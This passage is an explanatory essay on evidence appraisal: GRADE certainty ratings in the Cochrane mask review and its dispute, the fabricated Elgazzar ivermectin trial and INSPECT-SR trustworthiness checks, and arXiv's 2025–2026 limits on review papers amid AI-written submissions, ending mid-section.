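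The working group had already redefined certainty in 2017, as Hultcrantz, Schünemann and colleagues recall in *GRADE Certainty Ratings*. It now means how sure reviewers are that the true effect lies on one side of a threshold or within a range. Core GRADE limits reviewers to two thresholds. They can ask whether there is any effect, or whether the effect exceeds the minimal important difference, the smallest change patients would care about.

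The choice of threshold can change the rating even when the data stay the same. *Core GRADE 2* (Guyatt, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of corticosteroids for pneumonia, where the pooled trials showed 29 fewer deaths per 1,000 patients, with an interval from 52 fewer to 6 fewer. Reviewers who ask only whether the drugs prevent deaths would not lower the rating for imprecision, because the whole interval shows a benefit. If they ask whether the drugs prevent at least 10 deaths per 1,000, they would lower it, because the true number might be as low as 6. With a threshold of 5, they would not lower it.

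Core GRADE also has a clearer rule for lowering a rating by two levels. Reviewers should usually do so when the interval includes both an important benefit and an important harm. They can check their decision against the sentence they would write for patients. At high certainty a treatment "has" a benefit, at moderate certainty it "likely" has one, and at low certainty it "may" have one. At very low certainty, reviewers write that they are very uncertain. If "may" seems right and the evidence has no other problems, they should lower the rating by two levels for imprecision.

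If the confidence interval does not cross the threshold but the effect looks implausibly large (for instance, a risk reduction of more than 40 percent), reviewers check whether the trials together enrolled as many patients as a single properly sized trial would need. Trial Sequential Analysis uses a similar calculation, but here a shortfall in patients only lowers the certainty rating.

For risk of bias, reviewers first sort the studies into low and high risk. If the high-risk studies carry most of the weight in the meta-analysis, with suggested cutoffs of 55 or 65 percent, reviewers usually pool all the studies and lower the certainty rating. If the low-risk studies carry substantial weight, reviewers compare the two groups. In trials of corticosteroids for pneumonia, the drugs shortened hospital stays by 1 day in the low-risk trials and 4.4 days in the high-risk trials. The reviewers used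 only the low-risk trials and did not lower the rating. When the two groups agree, reviewers can use all the trials without lowering the rating, since the flaws apparently had little effect on the results.

Core GRADE keeps two of the three reasons for raising a rating and drops the third, confounding that would have hidden the effect. A large effect (a relative risk above 2 or below 0.5) can raise the rating one level, and a very large effect (above 5 or below 0.2) can raise it two.

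### The ratings in the mask review

*Physical interventions to interrupt or reduce the spread of respiratory viruses* (Jefferson, Dooley and colleagues, 2023) included 78 trials, 11 of them new, from a search up to October 2022. Twelve trials compared medical or surgical masks with no masks, ten in the community and two among health workers. Five compared surgical masks with N95 or similar respirators, which fit more closely and filter more finely. The review used the GRADE methods of the time, two years before Core GRADE.

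| Comparison and outcome | Trials | Participants | Risk ratio (95% interval) | Certainty | Reasons for lowering |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Masks or none: flu-like or covid-like illness | 9 | 276,917 | 0.95 (0.84 to 1.09) | Moderate | Risk of bias |
| Masks or none: laboratory-confirmed flu or covid | 6 | 13,919 | 1.01 (0.72 to 1.42) | Moderate | Imprecision |
| N95 or surgical: clinical respiratory illness | 3 | 7,799 | 0.70 (0.45 to 1.10) | Very low | Risk of bias, imprecision, inconsistency |
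| N95 or surgical: flu-like illness | 5 | 8,407 | 0.82 (0.66 to 1.03) | Low | Risk of bias, imprecision |
| N95 or surgical: laboratory-confirmed flu | 5 | 8,407 | 1.10 (0.90 to 1.34) | Moderate | Imprecision |

(The abstract gives 7,779 participants for the third row, and the summary table 7,799. Copying errors get into Cochrane reviews too.)

The last two rows cover the same people in the same five trials but have different ratings. Jefferson and colleagues lowered the rating for flu-like illness because the trials were not blinded, presumably since people who know which mask they have may report their symptoms differently. A laboratory test for influenza does not depend on what the wearer thinks, and they did not lower that rating for bias. Evidence on the harms of masks got the lowest rating because only three trials had counted harms and their reports were too inconsistent to pool.

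The "moderate" in the first row is more debatable. Jefferson and colleagues converted the risk ratio into 152 illnesses per 1,000 people with masks, against 160 without. The interval ran from 134 to 174, or from 26 fewer illnesses to 14 more. They did not count this as imprecise. If a difference of 10 illnesses per 1,000 matters, the interval includes both an important benefit and an important harm. Under Core GRADE, the evidence would then usually lose two levels for imprecision as well as the one for bias, which would make it very low certainty. If only a difference of 30 matters, the evidence loses nothing for imprecision and stays at moderate. The summary table gives no threshold, so a reader can't tell which of these judgments "moderate" reflects.

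Another Core GRADE rule favors the review, because it says reviewers should not lower a rating for a bias that would have exaggerated a difference when the trials found no important difference. If people in masks expected protection and so reported fewer symptoms, the lack of blinding made masks look better than they are, which makes the small estimate more believable. But wearing masks might instead have made people notice their symptoms more, and nobody can tell from the trials which happened.

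The review did not downgrade any of its mask ratings for indirectness, although only two of the twelve trials comparing masks with no masks tested protection against covid during the pandemic. The other ten focused mainly on influenza, often in seasons when little of it was circulating.

### The dispute

The review appeared on 30 January 2023. In its abstract, Jefferson and colleagues wrote that wearing masks in the community "probably makes little or no difference" to flu-like or covid-like illness. Further down, they wrote that the effects of masks were uncertain and that people's low adherence made firm conclusions difficult.

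On 5 February the journalist Maryanne Demasi published *Lead author of new Cochrane review speaks out* (2023), an interview with Tom Jefferson. He told her there was "just no evidence" that masks make any difference, and Demasi later quoted him as adding "Full stop". The *New York Times* columnist Bret Stephens repeated the remark under the headline "The Mask Mandates Did Nothing". An article republished by the University of Nebraska Medical Center (2023) collects other headlines, including one that 12 studies "prove" masks didn't work. NEJM Journal Watch, a digest for clinicians, reported that the review had found masking "not beneficial", though it mentioned the authors' cautions.

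Karla Soares-Weiser, editor-in-chief of the Cochrane Library, responded on 10 March in a statement from Cochrane (2023). She called "masks don't work" an "inaccurate and misleading interpretation". She wrote that the review had examined whether promoting masks slows the spread of viruses and that the results were inconclusive. The trials could not show whether wearing a mask protects people, because many participants did not wear theirs. In the trial with the most weight, 42.3 percent of people in the mask group wore one, against 13.3 percent in the comparison group. Soares-Weiser apologized for the wording of the plain-language summary and promised to work with the authors to change it. She also told the *New York Times* that Jefferson's remark was not accurate.

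Jefferson objected to the apology and to how Cochrane issued it. In *Still Open Season on Scientists* (2023), published in Trust the Evidence, the newsletter he writes with Carl Heneghan, he pointed out that the apology came from Cochrane and not from the review's authors, whom nobody had consulted. Thirteen days after the statement, they were still waiting for the promised discussions. Sensible Medicine's *The Cochrane Mask Fiasco* quotes him saying Cochrane had "thrown its own researchers under the bus again". In June 2024 Cochrane announced that it was no longer asking for changes to the review because they would not affect its scientific integrity. The Disinformation Chronicle, a newsletter hostile to Soares-Weiser, published an email in which the editor who had approved the review told its authors that he stood by its conclusions.

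Jefferson was right that the pooled trials showed no clear reduction in infections, and his complaint about procedure seems fair. But "no evidence" was too strong. The Bangladesh trial, which had the most weight, found about 10 percent less covid-like illness in villages where researchers gave out masks and promoted them. Most people will also take "no evidence of a difference" to mean that there is no difference.

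Soares-Weiser was right that the trials had tested mask promotion. In Bangladesh, promotion added about 29 mask wearers per 100 people. If the 10% overall fall in risk came entirely from those 29 people, their own risk fell by roughly a third (10/29 ≈ 0.34). This is only a rough illustration, because masks also protect other people, but it shows how a small effect of promoting masks can be consistent with a larger effect of wearing them.

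Soares-Weiser's word "inconclusive" doesn't fit Cochrane's published rating. In GRADE, moderate certainty of little or no difference is a finding that the effect is probably too small to matter. A journalist who reported that promoting masks probably did little would have been paraphrasing the abstract. The sentence she apologized for, which began "We are uncertain whether wearing masks", was closer to her view than the one about little or no difference.

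Outside experts faulted the certainty rating and its wording. *What the Cochrane Review Says About Masks For COVID-19 (2023)*, by the fact-checking site FactCheck.org, includes interviews with several of them. Benjamin Cowling, an epidemiologist at the University of Hong Kong, noted that the intervals extended to reductions of 16 and 28 percent, which are too large to call "little or no difference." Gideon Meyerowitz-Katz of the University of Wollongong found no major errors in the review but thought the certainty should have been rated very low because the authors had combined influenza with covid. Julii Brainard of the University of East Anglia thought combining them was reasonable but agreed that the main message should have been uncertainty.

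### Weak evidence and evidence of no effect

Reviewers can conclude that a treatment has no important effect only if the confidence interval is narrow enough to exclude every important effect. A wider interval that includes no effect shows only that the trials failed to settle the question. For laboratory-confirmed infection, the estimated risk ratio was almost exactly 1, which corresponds to no effect. Its interval ran from a 28 percent reduction to a 42 percent increase, which is too wide to rule out an important effect.

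Those six trials were too imprecise to reliably detect a modest benefit, as the arithmetic from the worked example of a living review shows. The interval corresponds to a standard error of about 0.17 on the log scale. If promoting masks truly cut infections by 15 percent, pooled trials of that precision would have had only about a 15 percent chance of showing a statistically significant benefit. Excluding any change of more than about 10 percent in either direction would have required roughly 13 times as much information.

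The same problem affected one of the two covid trials. Danish investigators found 18 percent fewer infections among people they gave masks. The difference was not statistically significant, but they had designed the trial to detect a reduction of at least 50 percent. Roger Chou, an expert in evidence-based medicine at Oregon Health & Science University, thought the Danish and Bangladeshi trials together were consistent with a small benefit. Meyerowitz-Katz added a third trial, then a preprint, and estimated that giving people masks and telling them to wear them cuts infections by about 13 percent.

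These estimates deserve some caution too, because the experts chose which trials to pool after the results were known, and with three trials a single disappointing one could change the answer. The flu-like illness result is also evidence against a large benefit from promoting masks, because its interval excludes any reduction of more than 16 percent. It still leaves open a reduction of the size that Chou and Cowling thought likely.

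### Whether the ratings are reliable

The experts who disagreed about the mask evidence had all read the same review. More generally, groups that apply GRADE to the same evidence may reach different conclusions because they differ in how they lower ratings for imprecision or treat small effects, according to *When probiotics guidelines differ*. Some disagreement arises earlier, when reviewers judge individual trials. Guyatt and Wang's team cites studies that found low agreement between raters using RoB 2, Cochrane's current tool for assessing risk of bias. The team recommends considering a simpler tool, ROBUST-RCT, but few reviewers have used it yet. Poor agreement between human raters also makes it hard to tell when an AI tool has judged bias correctly.

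Reviewers can agree about every flaw in a study and still classify its risk of bias differently. One review rated a trial as high risk if it had one serious flaw, another required two for its cohort studies, and a third required three. Guyatt and Wang's team considers a threshold of one or two reasonable and anything higher questionable, but has no way to settle the matter because nobody knows how often a risk of bias leads to actual bias. Such choices can change many ratings. In the living review of psoriasis drugs, nearly half of the trials changed category after a switch of tools.

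The argument for GRADE is that it makes these judgments visible. Jefferson and colleagues explained every lowered rating in a footnote, so a reader who disagrees with a judgment can change it and work out the new certainty level. The footnotes don't help the many people who read only the word "moderate".

Like many reviews, *Non-randomised evaluations of strategies to increase participant retention in randomised controlled trials* states that the lower the certainty of the evidence, the more likely further research is to change the estimate. Researchers can test this by rating bodies of evidence as they stood at an earlier date, then checking whether the highly rated estimates changed less as trials were added. The 2017 definition is harder to test because it concerns the true effect, which nobody observes and a later large trial can only estimate.

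Single cases can mislead in such a test. The streptokinase trials available in 1973 would probably get a poor rating today, given the flaws that Boesen and Gluud found, yet data from tens of thousands of further patients hardly changed the estimate. That doesn't refute GRADE, since some poorly rated estimates will be right by luck. A low rating is a reason to expect later trials to change the estimate, but it doesn't show that the estimate is wrong.

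### Laboratory and observational evidence

A more basic objection is that GRADE discounts good evidence from outside randomized trials. *Protocol* (Greenhalgh, Helm and colleagues, 2025), a plan for a new kind of mask review, compares the Cochrane review with a 2024 narrative review led by Trisha Greenhalgh. The Cochrane team considered only trials and found the evidence weak. Greenhalgh's 2024 team also drew on mechanistic evidence, which concerns how masks work, and called the case for masks strong and consistent.

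Greenhalgh and colleagues argue that a causal claim generally needs both an association and a mechanism that explains it. For masks, the mechanism includes both how fabric filters particles and whether people obey a rule to wear one. They also list reasons why trials tend to underestimate how well masks work. Most trials measured only whether the wearer got infected, not whether the mask protected other people. Many enrolled too few people because their designers overestimated how many would catch the disease. Health workers who wear masks at work can still catch a virus at home.

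One reply is that a mechanism shows only that something could work. Meyerowitz-Katz pointed out that an N95 that stops particles in laboratory tests on mannequins does little for people who hate wearing it or wear it badly. Sensible Medicine said that citing weaker studies once the trial results were out was like citing results in mice after a drug had failed in patients. That comparison is unfair to masks, since the trials were far too small to count as a failure, but many medical treatments have made sense in theory and did not help.

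Observational studies have misled people too. Several found that the more coffee people drank, the more likely they were to get pancreatic cancer. Smoking was the real cause, and heavy smokers also drank more coffee. Chou noted that observational studies generally associate masks with a lower risk of covid, but people who wear masks may also avoid crowds.

GRADE allows higher certainty for observational evidence when an effect is dramatic. For example, it was clear without a trial that insulin saves people in diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes. The objection has more force for small effects. A measure that cuts infections by 15 percent has a relative risk of 0.85, far from the 0.5 that Core GRADE requires for a large effect. Unless there is a convincing dose-response gradient, observational evidence for it will stay at low certainty, however many careful studies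 there are. Defenders of GRADE can rightly answer that confounding most easily imitates effects of this size, but if a measure is hard to test in trials, policymakers may have only low-certainty evidence indefinitely.

Greenhalgh and colleagues plan to combine the two kinds of evidence in a statistical model that estimates how confident readers should be that masks work. They will choose the most robust and influential studies of each type instead of including every eligible one, which gives them some of the freedom that systematic methods are meant to remove. That freedom is a concern because few people start out neutral about masks. Greenhalgh had already concluded that masks work, and Jefferson disclosed in the Cochrane review that he had published opinions about them in the popular media.

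Mechanistic evidence may be more useful for explaining the trials' results than for overriding them. If a mask filters well in the laboratory but a trial finds little benefit, the participants may not have worn it, it may have fitted badly, or they may have caught the virus somewhere they weren't wearing it. Each explanation calls for a different response, and a pooled risk ratio doesn't show which one is right.

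## Ivermectin and the problem of unreliable preprints

Reviewers who rate certainty with GRADE assume that the trials happened more or less as reported. At least one trial of ivermectin, a cheap drug against parasites that many people hoped would treat covid, probably did not happen as reported. A preprint describing the trial appeared in late 2020 and stayed online for eight months before the preprint server removed it. In 2021, two teams pooled the trial with others and concluded that the drug cut deaths by more than half.

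### The preprint and the meta-analyses

On 13 November 2020, six researchers from two Egyptian universities uploaded the paper to the preprint server Research Square, according to Grftr News' *Why Was a Major Study on Ivermectin for COVID-19 Just Retracted?*. The lead author was Ahmed Elgazzar, an emeritus professor. The paper covered both treatment and prevention and reported enormous effects. Astral Codex Ten's *Ivermectin* describes one comparison in which 2 patients died with the drug and 20 without it. The paper received more than 150,000 views and 30 citations, according to *Ivermectin Prescription Fill Rates Among U.S. Military Members*.

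Andrew Hill, a clinical researcher at the University of Liverpool, presented an early meta-analysis of ivermectin trials around the start of 2021. The risk ratio for death was 0.17 (95 percent interval 0.08 to 0.35), an 83 percent reduction. Paul Sax, who handled Hill's paper as a journal editor, writes in *The Rise and Fall of Ivermectin* (NEJM Journal Watch, 2022) that Hill had contacted the researchers behind the largest trial, who repeatedly assured him that their data were sound. By the time the paper had passed peer review, further trials had lowered the estimated reduction to 56 percent. The paper was published on 6 July 2021.

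A British team published a second meta-analysis that month, with 15 trials and 2,438 patients in its analysis of deaths. The risk ratio was 0.38 (0.19 to 0.73), which the team rated as moderate-certainty evidence. The team followed much of the advice in methods guides. Two people extracted the data, and the reviewers appraised risk of bias, looked for publication bias and ran a Trial Sequential Analysis. The sequential analysis put the number of patients needed at 1,810, fewer than the team already had. But the team had set it to detect a 62 percent reduction in the risk of death, the same reduction the meta-analysis had found. A fabricated trial that exaggerated the benefit would therefore also have lowered the number of patients required.

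The Egyptian researchers had "sort of" made their data available, in the words of Nick Brown, a psychologist who blogs as steamtraen (2021). The file was locked with the password 1234. After Jack Lawrence, a medical student, raised the alarm, Brown and others examined the file. Seo (2022) recounts in *Zombie Therapies* that most of the deaths were dated before the trial enrolled its first patient, and that about 80 patients appeared more than once. Some records repeated in groups of four, as if someone had copied and pasted the same four patients.

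Research Square withdrew the preprint on 14 July 2021, the day after it received the complaints and eight days after Hill's paper came out. Elgazzar denied the accusations and said he'd had no chance to reply. The journal announced that Hill's team would retract its paper and submit a version without the trial. But the original still had no link to the warning when Retraction Watch's *Ivermectin meta-analysis to be retracted, revised, say authors* (2021) appeared in August.

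### The estimates without the trial

Newspapers reported a claim that removing this one trial would entirely reverse most of the positive meta-analyses. *Ivermectin for Prevention and Treatment of COVID-19 Infection* (Bryant, Lawrie and Fordham, 2021), a letter defending the British meta-analysis, reports the results of rerunning that analysis without Elgazzar's data. The risk ratio for death rose from 0.38 to 0.51 (0.27 to 0.95), still a statistically significant benefit. The letter also notes that WHO's guideline panel had left the trial out in March 2021 and still found an 81 percent reduction in the odds of death.

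They were right on the narrow point, but dropping one trial shows only how much the result depends on that trial, and the others had problems too. For prevention, dropping one trial changed the risk ratio only from 0.14 to 0.13. Hill, Mirchandani and colleagues (2022), in *Ivermectin for the prevention of COVID-19*, found four prevention trials and rated one as potentially fraudulent, two as having a high risk of bias and one as raising some concerns. An estimate that barely changes when one bad trial is removed is hardly robust if it then rests on two or three weak ones. WHO's panel seems to have drawn the safer conclusion from the mortality data by recommending ivermectin only within clinical trials, despite the apparent 81 percent reduction in deaths.

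In their replacement paper, *Ivermectin for COVID-19*, Hill, Mirchandani and Pilkington (2022) sorted the treatment trials by quality. They reported a risk ratio for death of 0.08 (0.02 to 0.35) in the potentially fraudulent trial and 0.96 (0.56 to 1.66) in the trials at low risk of bias. On the log scale, those intervals correspond to standard errors of about 0.73 and 0.28, which give inverse-variance weights of about 1.9 and 13. Pooling the two results with these weights gives a risk ratio of about 0.70. The potentially fraudulent trial has only an eighth of the total weight, but its result is so extreme that including it changes the estimated reduction in deaths from 4 percent to 30 percent.

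The 2022 update of Cochrane's *Ivermectin for preventing and treating COVID-19* took a stricter approach, accepting only trials that investigators had registered in advance. It dropped seven of the 14 trials in the previous version, six because they had not been registered in advance and one because it was not randomized. The reviewers also checked for ethics approval and plausible results, and put doubtful trials on hold until the investigators answered questions, according to the Liverpool School of Tropical Medicine's *Ivermectin for COVID-19 review update*. Four new trials brought the total to 11, with 3,409 participants. Another 28 trials were awaiting clarification or published results.

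Cochrane's reviewers excluded trials that compared ivermectin with drugs that don't work against covid, so they would have left out Elgazzar's treatment data in any case, because his comparison group received hydroxychloroquine. Specifying a review's question tightly can keep out a bad trial before anyone recognizes it as bad.

| Analysis of deaths | Risk ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|
| Hill's first presentation, early 2021 | 0.17 (0.08 to 0.35) |
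| British meta-analysis, July 2021 | 0.38 (0.19 to 0.73) |
| The same, without Elgazzar's trial | 0.51 (0.27 to 0.95) |
| Hill's 2022 paper, trials at low risk of bias | 0.96 (0.56 to 1.66) |
| Cochrane 2022, hospital patients (3 trials) | 0.60 (0.14 to 2.51) |
| Cochrane 2022, outpatients (6 trials) | 0.77 (0.47 to 1.25) |

The Cochrane result for hospital patients has very low certainty, and its 230 participants were too few to support much more. For outpatients, the reviewers concluded with moderate certainty that ivermectin probably makes little or no difference to deaths. As with masks, the confidence interval includes a worthwhile relative reduction, but few outpatients died in either group, so the absolute reduction would be small.

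In a larger placebo-controlled trial described in *A Comprehensive Review on the Efficacy of Several Pharmacologic Agents*, ivermectin did not reduce hospital admissions. The trial's 3,515 patients were apparently spread over several treatments. *INSPECT-SR* (Wilkinson, Heal and colleagues, 2025) summarizes later evidence, including two other large outpatient trials, ACTIV-6 and PRINCIPLE, as showing modest or no benefit. In March 2026, *The role of ivermectin in the prevention and treatment of SARS-CoV-2 infection* pooled 40 randomized trials and found no significant effect on deaths. Without the trials at high risk of bias, the risk ratio was 0.93 (0.74 to 1.18). That interval excludes anything close to the halving of deaths that the 2021 reviews reported, but it does not exclude a reduction of a quarter.

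### Why risk-of-bias tools missed the problem

The British team rated Elgazzar's trial satisfactory on two of the most important items, how the investigators generated the random sequence and how they concealed it from the people enrolling patients. The team had also emailed the authors and received data, presumably summary figures. When critics objected to the trial, Bryant, Lawrie and Fordham answered that it met their protocol's criteria and that doubts about reliability belonged in the risk-of-bias assessment.

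Risk-of-bias tools aren't designed to detect fabricated trials. Reviewers use them to judge whether a trial run the way the investigators describe could give misleading results, and someone who invents a trial can easily describe perfect randomization. A trial whose investigator honestly reports that 12 patients dropped out can be rated worse than one whose investigator falsely reports that none did.

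Wilkinson, Heal and colleagues (2025) found the same gap outside covid research. In *Assessing the feasibility and impact of clinical trial trustworthiness checks*, they tried 72 possible checks on 95 trials from 50 Cochrane reviews. Assessors had some concerns about the authenticity of 25 percent of the trials and serious concerns about 6 percent. These judgments showed no relationship to the reviews' risk-of-bias or GRADE ratings. Removing every trial that raised concerns would have left 22 percent of the meta-analyses with no trials.

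Those percentages are probably poor estimates of how common fabrication is. The assessors did not need experience investigating fraud, many found the checks hard to apply, and the team thinks some of their suspicion was unwarranted. The 22 percent figure also depends on the choice of small meta-analyses, more than half of which contained a single trial. The lack of any relationship between suspicion and risk of bias is more useful, although noisy suspicions would also weaken a real relationship.

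### How reviewers check whether a trial is real

The quickest checks need no statistics. Reviewers look for a retraction or an editor's expression of concern, then check whether the same team's other papers have had either. They also compare the paper with its registration. If a trial was registered before the first patient joined, it has a dated plan that can't have been written to fit the data. Late registration alone doesn't prove that a trial is false, since honest doctors in a pandemic can neglect paperwork. Cochrane's rule excluding late-registered trials from its ivermectin review may therefore have removed some genuine trials along with the false ones.

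The next place to look is the baseline table, which lists the age, sex, weight and illnesses of each group before treatment. Chance assignment leaves some differences between groups, so groups that match too closely on everything are suspicious, and so are groups that differ wildly. Even the group sizes can be informative. If investigators had really assigned 200 patients by tossing a coin, they would have got exactly 100 in each group only about 6 percent of the time. (Many trials use methods that force equal numbers, so a reviewer has to read how the assignment worked.)

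Some reported numbers are arithmetically impossible. Suppose a paper gives 3.47 as the average number of previous illnesses among 20 patients. Each patient's count is a whole number, so the total is too, and the average must be a multiple of 1/20, or 0.05. It could be 3.45 or 3.50, but not 3.47. This check is less useful in larger groups, and with 100 or more patients it doesn't work at all, because every average to two decimal places is possible. An impossible number may also be a typing error, which is a reason to write to the authors before excluding the trial.

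Fabrication is easiest to see in patient-level data, which have one row for each person. Summary tables could not have revealed that Elgazzar's data repeated patients or included people who had died before the trial began. Lawrence and others later argued that the ivermectin case showed the risk of meta-analyses that use summary data alone, according to *Translational stewardship in pandemic therapeutics*. Hill's team also called on investigators to share patient-level data.

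Requesting patient-level data helps only if someone examines them. Reviewers can search for duplicate rows, compare dates of admission and death with the enrollment period, check each patient against the eligibility criteria, and recalculate the published results. These checks take time and some skill, and a careful forger could pass them. Investigators may also refuse to share data for reasons unrelated to fraud, such as patients' privacy. If reviewers excluded every trial without patient-level data, they would lose much genuine evidence, especially from older trials whose files no longer exist.

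### INSPECT-SR

INSPECT-SR is a tool for checking trials when reviewers have only the published papers and registrations. Its developers began with 116 possible checks, 76 of which didn't need patient-level data. After a test run on Cochrane reviews, they had 69, which they put to a Delphi survey between November 2023 and April 2024. They kept the 29 checks that at least 80 percent of the 134 people who completed the second round rated 7 or more out of 9 for usefulness. Meetings in June and July 2024 reduced these to 21.

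Three of the 21 checks concern notices such as retractions. Five cover ethics approval, registration, and whether the team could plausibly have recruited the patients and done the work with the resources it reported. Two are for copied text and manipulated figures. The other 11 concern the results, and include the baseline and whole-number checks as well as checks for implausible dropout and contradictions between tables and text.

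Wilkinson and colleagues recommend that two reviewers independently apply the tool to every eligible trial before they extract data or appraise bias. The reviewers judge whether each group of checks raises no concerns, some concerns or serious concerns, and the overall judgment should usually be at least as severe as the worst of these. They exclude trials with serious concerns from the review, and run the analysis with and without trials that have some concerns. No fixed number of failed checks leads to exclusion. A serious concern is not an accusation of fraud, because an honest mistake can also make a trial worthless.

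Forty people tested a draft on real trials between October 2024 and February 2025. They took a median of 45 minutes per trial, and 37 thought their judgments were reasonable. At that speed, two reviewers would need a combined 30 hours for a review of 20 trials, and nearly 1,400 hours for the 924 trials in the Pan American Health Organization's living review. Practice should make them faster, and they can stop as soon as they find a serious concern.

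Users' satisfaction doesn't show that the tool catches false trials, and this will be hard to establish. The developers warn against treating retractions as the correct answers when testing it, since editors retract papers inconsistently. Measuring how often two pairs of reviewers reach the same verdict on the same trial would still help, because raters agree poorly on risk of bias. The developers also acknowledge that forgers could use the list to make better forgeries, but they expect it to catch and deter many more forgers than it helps.

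The paper on INSPECT-SR came out as a preprint in 2025. According to Cochrane's *New tool detects problematic trials before they distort evidence*, the developers had submitted the tool for Cochrane's formal endorsement. Cochrane trained review authors to use it in a March 2026 session, *INSPECT-SR*, and by June was encouraging authors to apply a tool of this kind when they update a review. A version for patient-level data is in development, and the team plans others for journal editors and for non-randomized studies.

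### Retracted trials in reviews and guidelines

A false result can remain in systematic reviews after the paper that reported it is retracted. Wilkinson and colleagues cite an investigation that found 847 systematic reviews with at least one retracted trial in a meta-analysis. Excluding the retracted trials changed the size of the effect in 16 percent of the meta-analyses and its direction in just over 8 percent. Most of the pooled results therefore held up, but the investigation counted only retracted trials, and editors can take years to retract a trial or never do so.

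Clinical guidelines can pass errors from unreliable trials on to doctors. Britain's National Institute for Health and Care Excellence reversed its recommendation on the Fetal Pillow, a device for difficult births, after a journal retracted a trial of it. Wilkinson and colleagues note that the trial's abstract already seemed to contain statistical anomalies. *Retracted Publications Referenced in Clinical Guidelines*, by Besançon, Cabanac and Weber-Boer, draws on records of 20,553 guidelines and 63,047 retractions to measure the wider problem. Earlier research had found that reviews and guidelines cite some trials even after they have been retracted.

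Cochrane (2026) announced new rules in June for reviews that include retracted trials. It now checks its register of trials against the Retraction Watch database and adds a notice to each affected published review. The review's authors then assess how much the trial matters to the findings, and editors decide whether to retract the review too. Authors can't just delete the trial and republish, because the review would have a new date without a new search, and readers would assume it was up to date.

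Cochrane has set no threshold for retracting a review. Some of the people it consulted thought it was enough for 15 percent of the data to come from a retracted trial, some wanted more than half, and others thought this should rarely be a sufficient reason. The ivermectin case is a reason not to rely on a percentage alone, since a trial with an eighth of the weight could account for almost all the apparent benefit.

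### Using preprints despite the risk

Excluding preprints would have discarded most of the evidence on ivermectin in spring 2021, because only six of the 22 treatment trials in the British review had appeared in peer-reviewed journals. It could also have introduced a different bias, since journals may never publish disappointing trials, as happened with antidepressants.

Peer review also offers little defense against invented data. Hill's meta-analysis passed peer review even though it included Elgazzar's trial. Wilkinson and colleagues cite an estimate by the anesthetist John Carlisle that 26 percent of the randomized trials submitted to the journal *Anaesthesia* were problematic, so editors face the same difficulty as reviewers. Research Square removed Elgazzar's preprint within a day of the complaints. Critics could check the trial because the preprint came with a data file, which many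 journal articles lack.

Preprints expose reviewers to work that nobody independent has read, at the moment when a striking result has the most influence. By August 2021, American pharmacies were dispensing about 24 times as much ivermectin as before the pandemic, and poison centers were getting more calls about it. The Egyptian preprint was only one cause, and doctors were promoting the drug for other reasons. But the meta-analyses gave them numbers that looked like the best kind of medical evidence.

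The value of speed depends on how people will use the results. A preprint may be enough to justify starting or continuing a large trial. Changing treatment based on small, unreviewed trials is harder to defend, particularly if it makes patients less willing to join the trial that would settle the question.

The usual compromise is to include preprints and label them. The British team did this, with a column in its table of trials showing which data came from journals, preprints or emails. Labels don't change the pooled estimate, so reviewers also run the analysis with and without preprints, preferably as specified in their protocol. The 2026 ivermectin meta-analysis reports that its results held with or without grey literature, meaning material from outside journals. This is limited reassurance, because by then large trials had made the estimate more stable, and in early 2021 there were hardly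 any. The comparison also can't detect a fabricated trial published in a journal, so reviewers need a second comparison that leaves out trials of doubtful authenticity.

Reviewers then have to link the versions of each paper to avoid double counting and to catch changes in the results. Elgazzar's preprint was in its third version when Brown examined it. A journal can also retract an article while its preprint stays online without a warning, a problem that *Downstream Retraction of Preprinted Research in the Life and Medical Sciences* (2022) set out to measure. Even the record of Hill's retracted paper can confuse readers. The abstract now in PubMed, the main medical database, under *Meta-analysis of Randomized Trials of Ivermectin to Treat SARS-CoV-2 Infection* (2021) leaves out the trials at high risk of bias and gives a risk ratio of 0.90, with no significant benefit, so it doesn't explain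 why the original caused such excitement.

Finally, reviewers check every included study for retractions and withdrawals just before they publish, and again afterward. In living reviews, they can do this at each monthly search. In other reviews, it has usually depended on someone remembering, and Cochrane is now building a system to alert reviewers when a journal retracts a trial they have included.

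## arXiv's limits on review papers and on submissions

Much AI research, including a good deal of alignment research, first appears on arXiv, a preprint server that has run since 1991 and also serves physics and mathematics. Its moderators, who are volunteers with advanced degrees, check that each paper meets basic scholarly standards, would interest researchers and is in the right category, but they don't peer-review it. As submissions grew, arXiv changed its rules twice to protect the moderators' time. On 31 October 2025 it stopped accepting computer-science reviews and position papers that had not passed peer review, and on 1 October 2026 it limited every submitter to two new papers a month.

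### The rule on reviews and position papers

*Attention Authors* (2025) announced that authors can submit a review or position paper to arXiv's computer-science section only after a journal or conference has peer-reviewed and accepted it. (A position paper argues for a view.) Authors must supply proof of the peer review, and 404 Media quotes arXiv's warning that moderators will probably reject papers without it. Research papers are exempt, including those on the social effects of technology. The Decoder reports that arXiv may extend the rule to other fields if they receive similar waves of AI-generated papers.

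arXiv described this as stricter enforcement and not as a new policy. Its list of accepted content had never included reviews or position papers, but moderators used to let them in at their discretion, when they were rare and usually good. Language models then made them easy to write, and arXiv was soon receiving hundreds of reviews a month. It had no resources to check their quality, so it left that job to journals and conferences.

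### Estimates of AI-written papers

The announcement gave no figures for how many of these reviews AI had written. *LLM-Generated or Human-Written?* (Elazar and Antoniak, 2026) estimated the share from papers posted between 2020 and 2025.

They first had to separate reviews from other papers. They labeled 200 computer-science papers by hand from the title and abstract, counting position papers as reviews. Half the papers contained words such as "survey" or "overview", and half contained words such as "dataset". They used 60 papers to choose among four language models and 140 to test them. The model they chose, Google's Gemma 2 from 2024, had a recall of 91.2 percent and a precision of 92.9 percent.

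Precision is probably lower across arXiv as a whole, where reviews are much rarer than in the test set. The scores imply that the model wrongly labeled 4 of 83 non-review papers as reviews. If it made that mistake equally often across arXiv, more than half of the 12,133 computer-science reviews estimated for 2025 would not be reviews. The true error rate is likely lower, because the test set included unusually many papers with review-like wording. Still, the study probably counts too many reviews, and a lower count would strengthen its main finding.

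Elazar and Antoniak then used two methods to detect AI writing. Alpha estimates the AI-written share of a group of papers from their adjectives, without classifying individual papers. Pangram, a commercial classifier, labels papers one at a time. To save money, they ran Pangram on only 100 papers per month in each field, and they counted papers labeled "possibly AI" as AI-written.

To measure false positives, they tried both methods on computer-science papers from 2020 to 2022, nearly all of which predate ChatGPT. Pangram flagged none. Alpha put the AI-written share at 13.1 percent for reviews and 1.9 percent for other papers, so they corrected its later estimates with a standard formula:

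corrected share = (raw share − false-positive rate) / (1 − false-positive rate)

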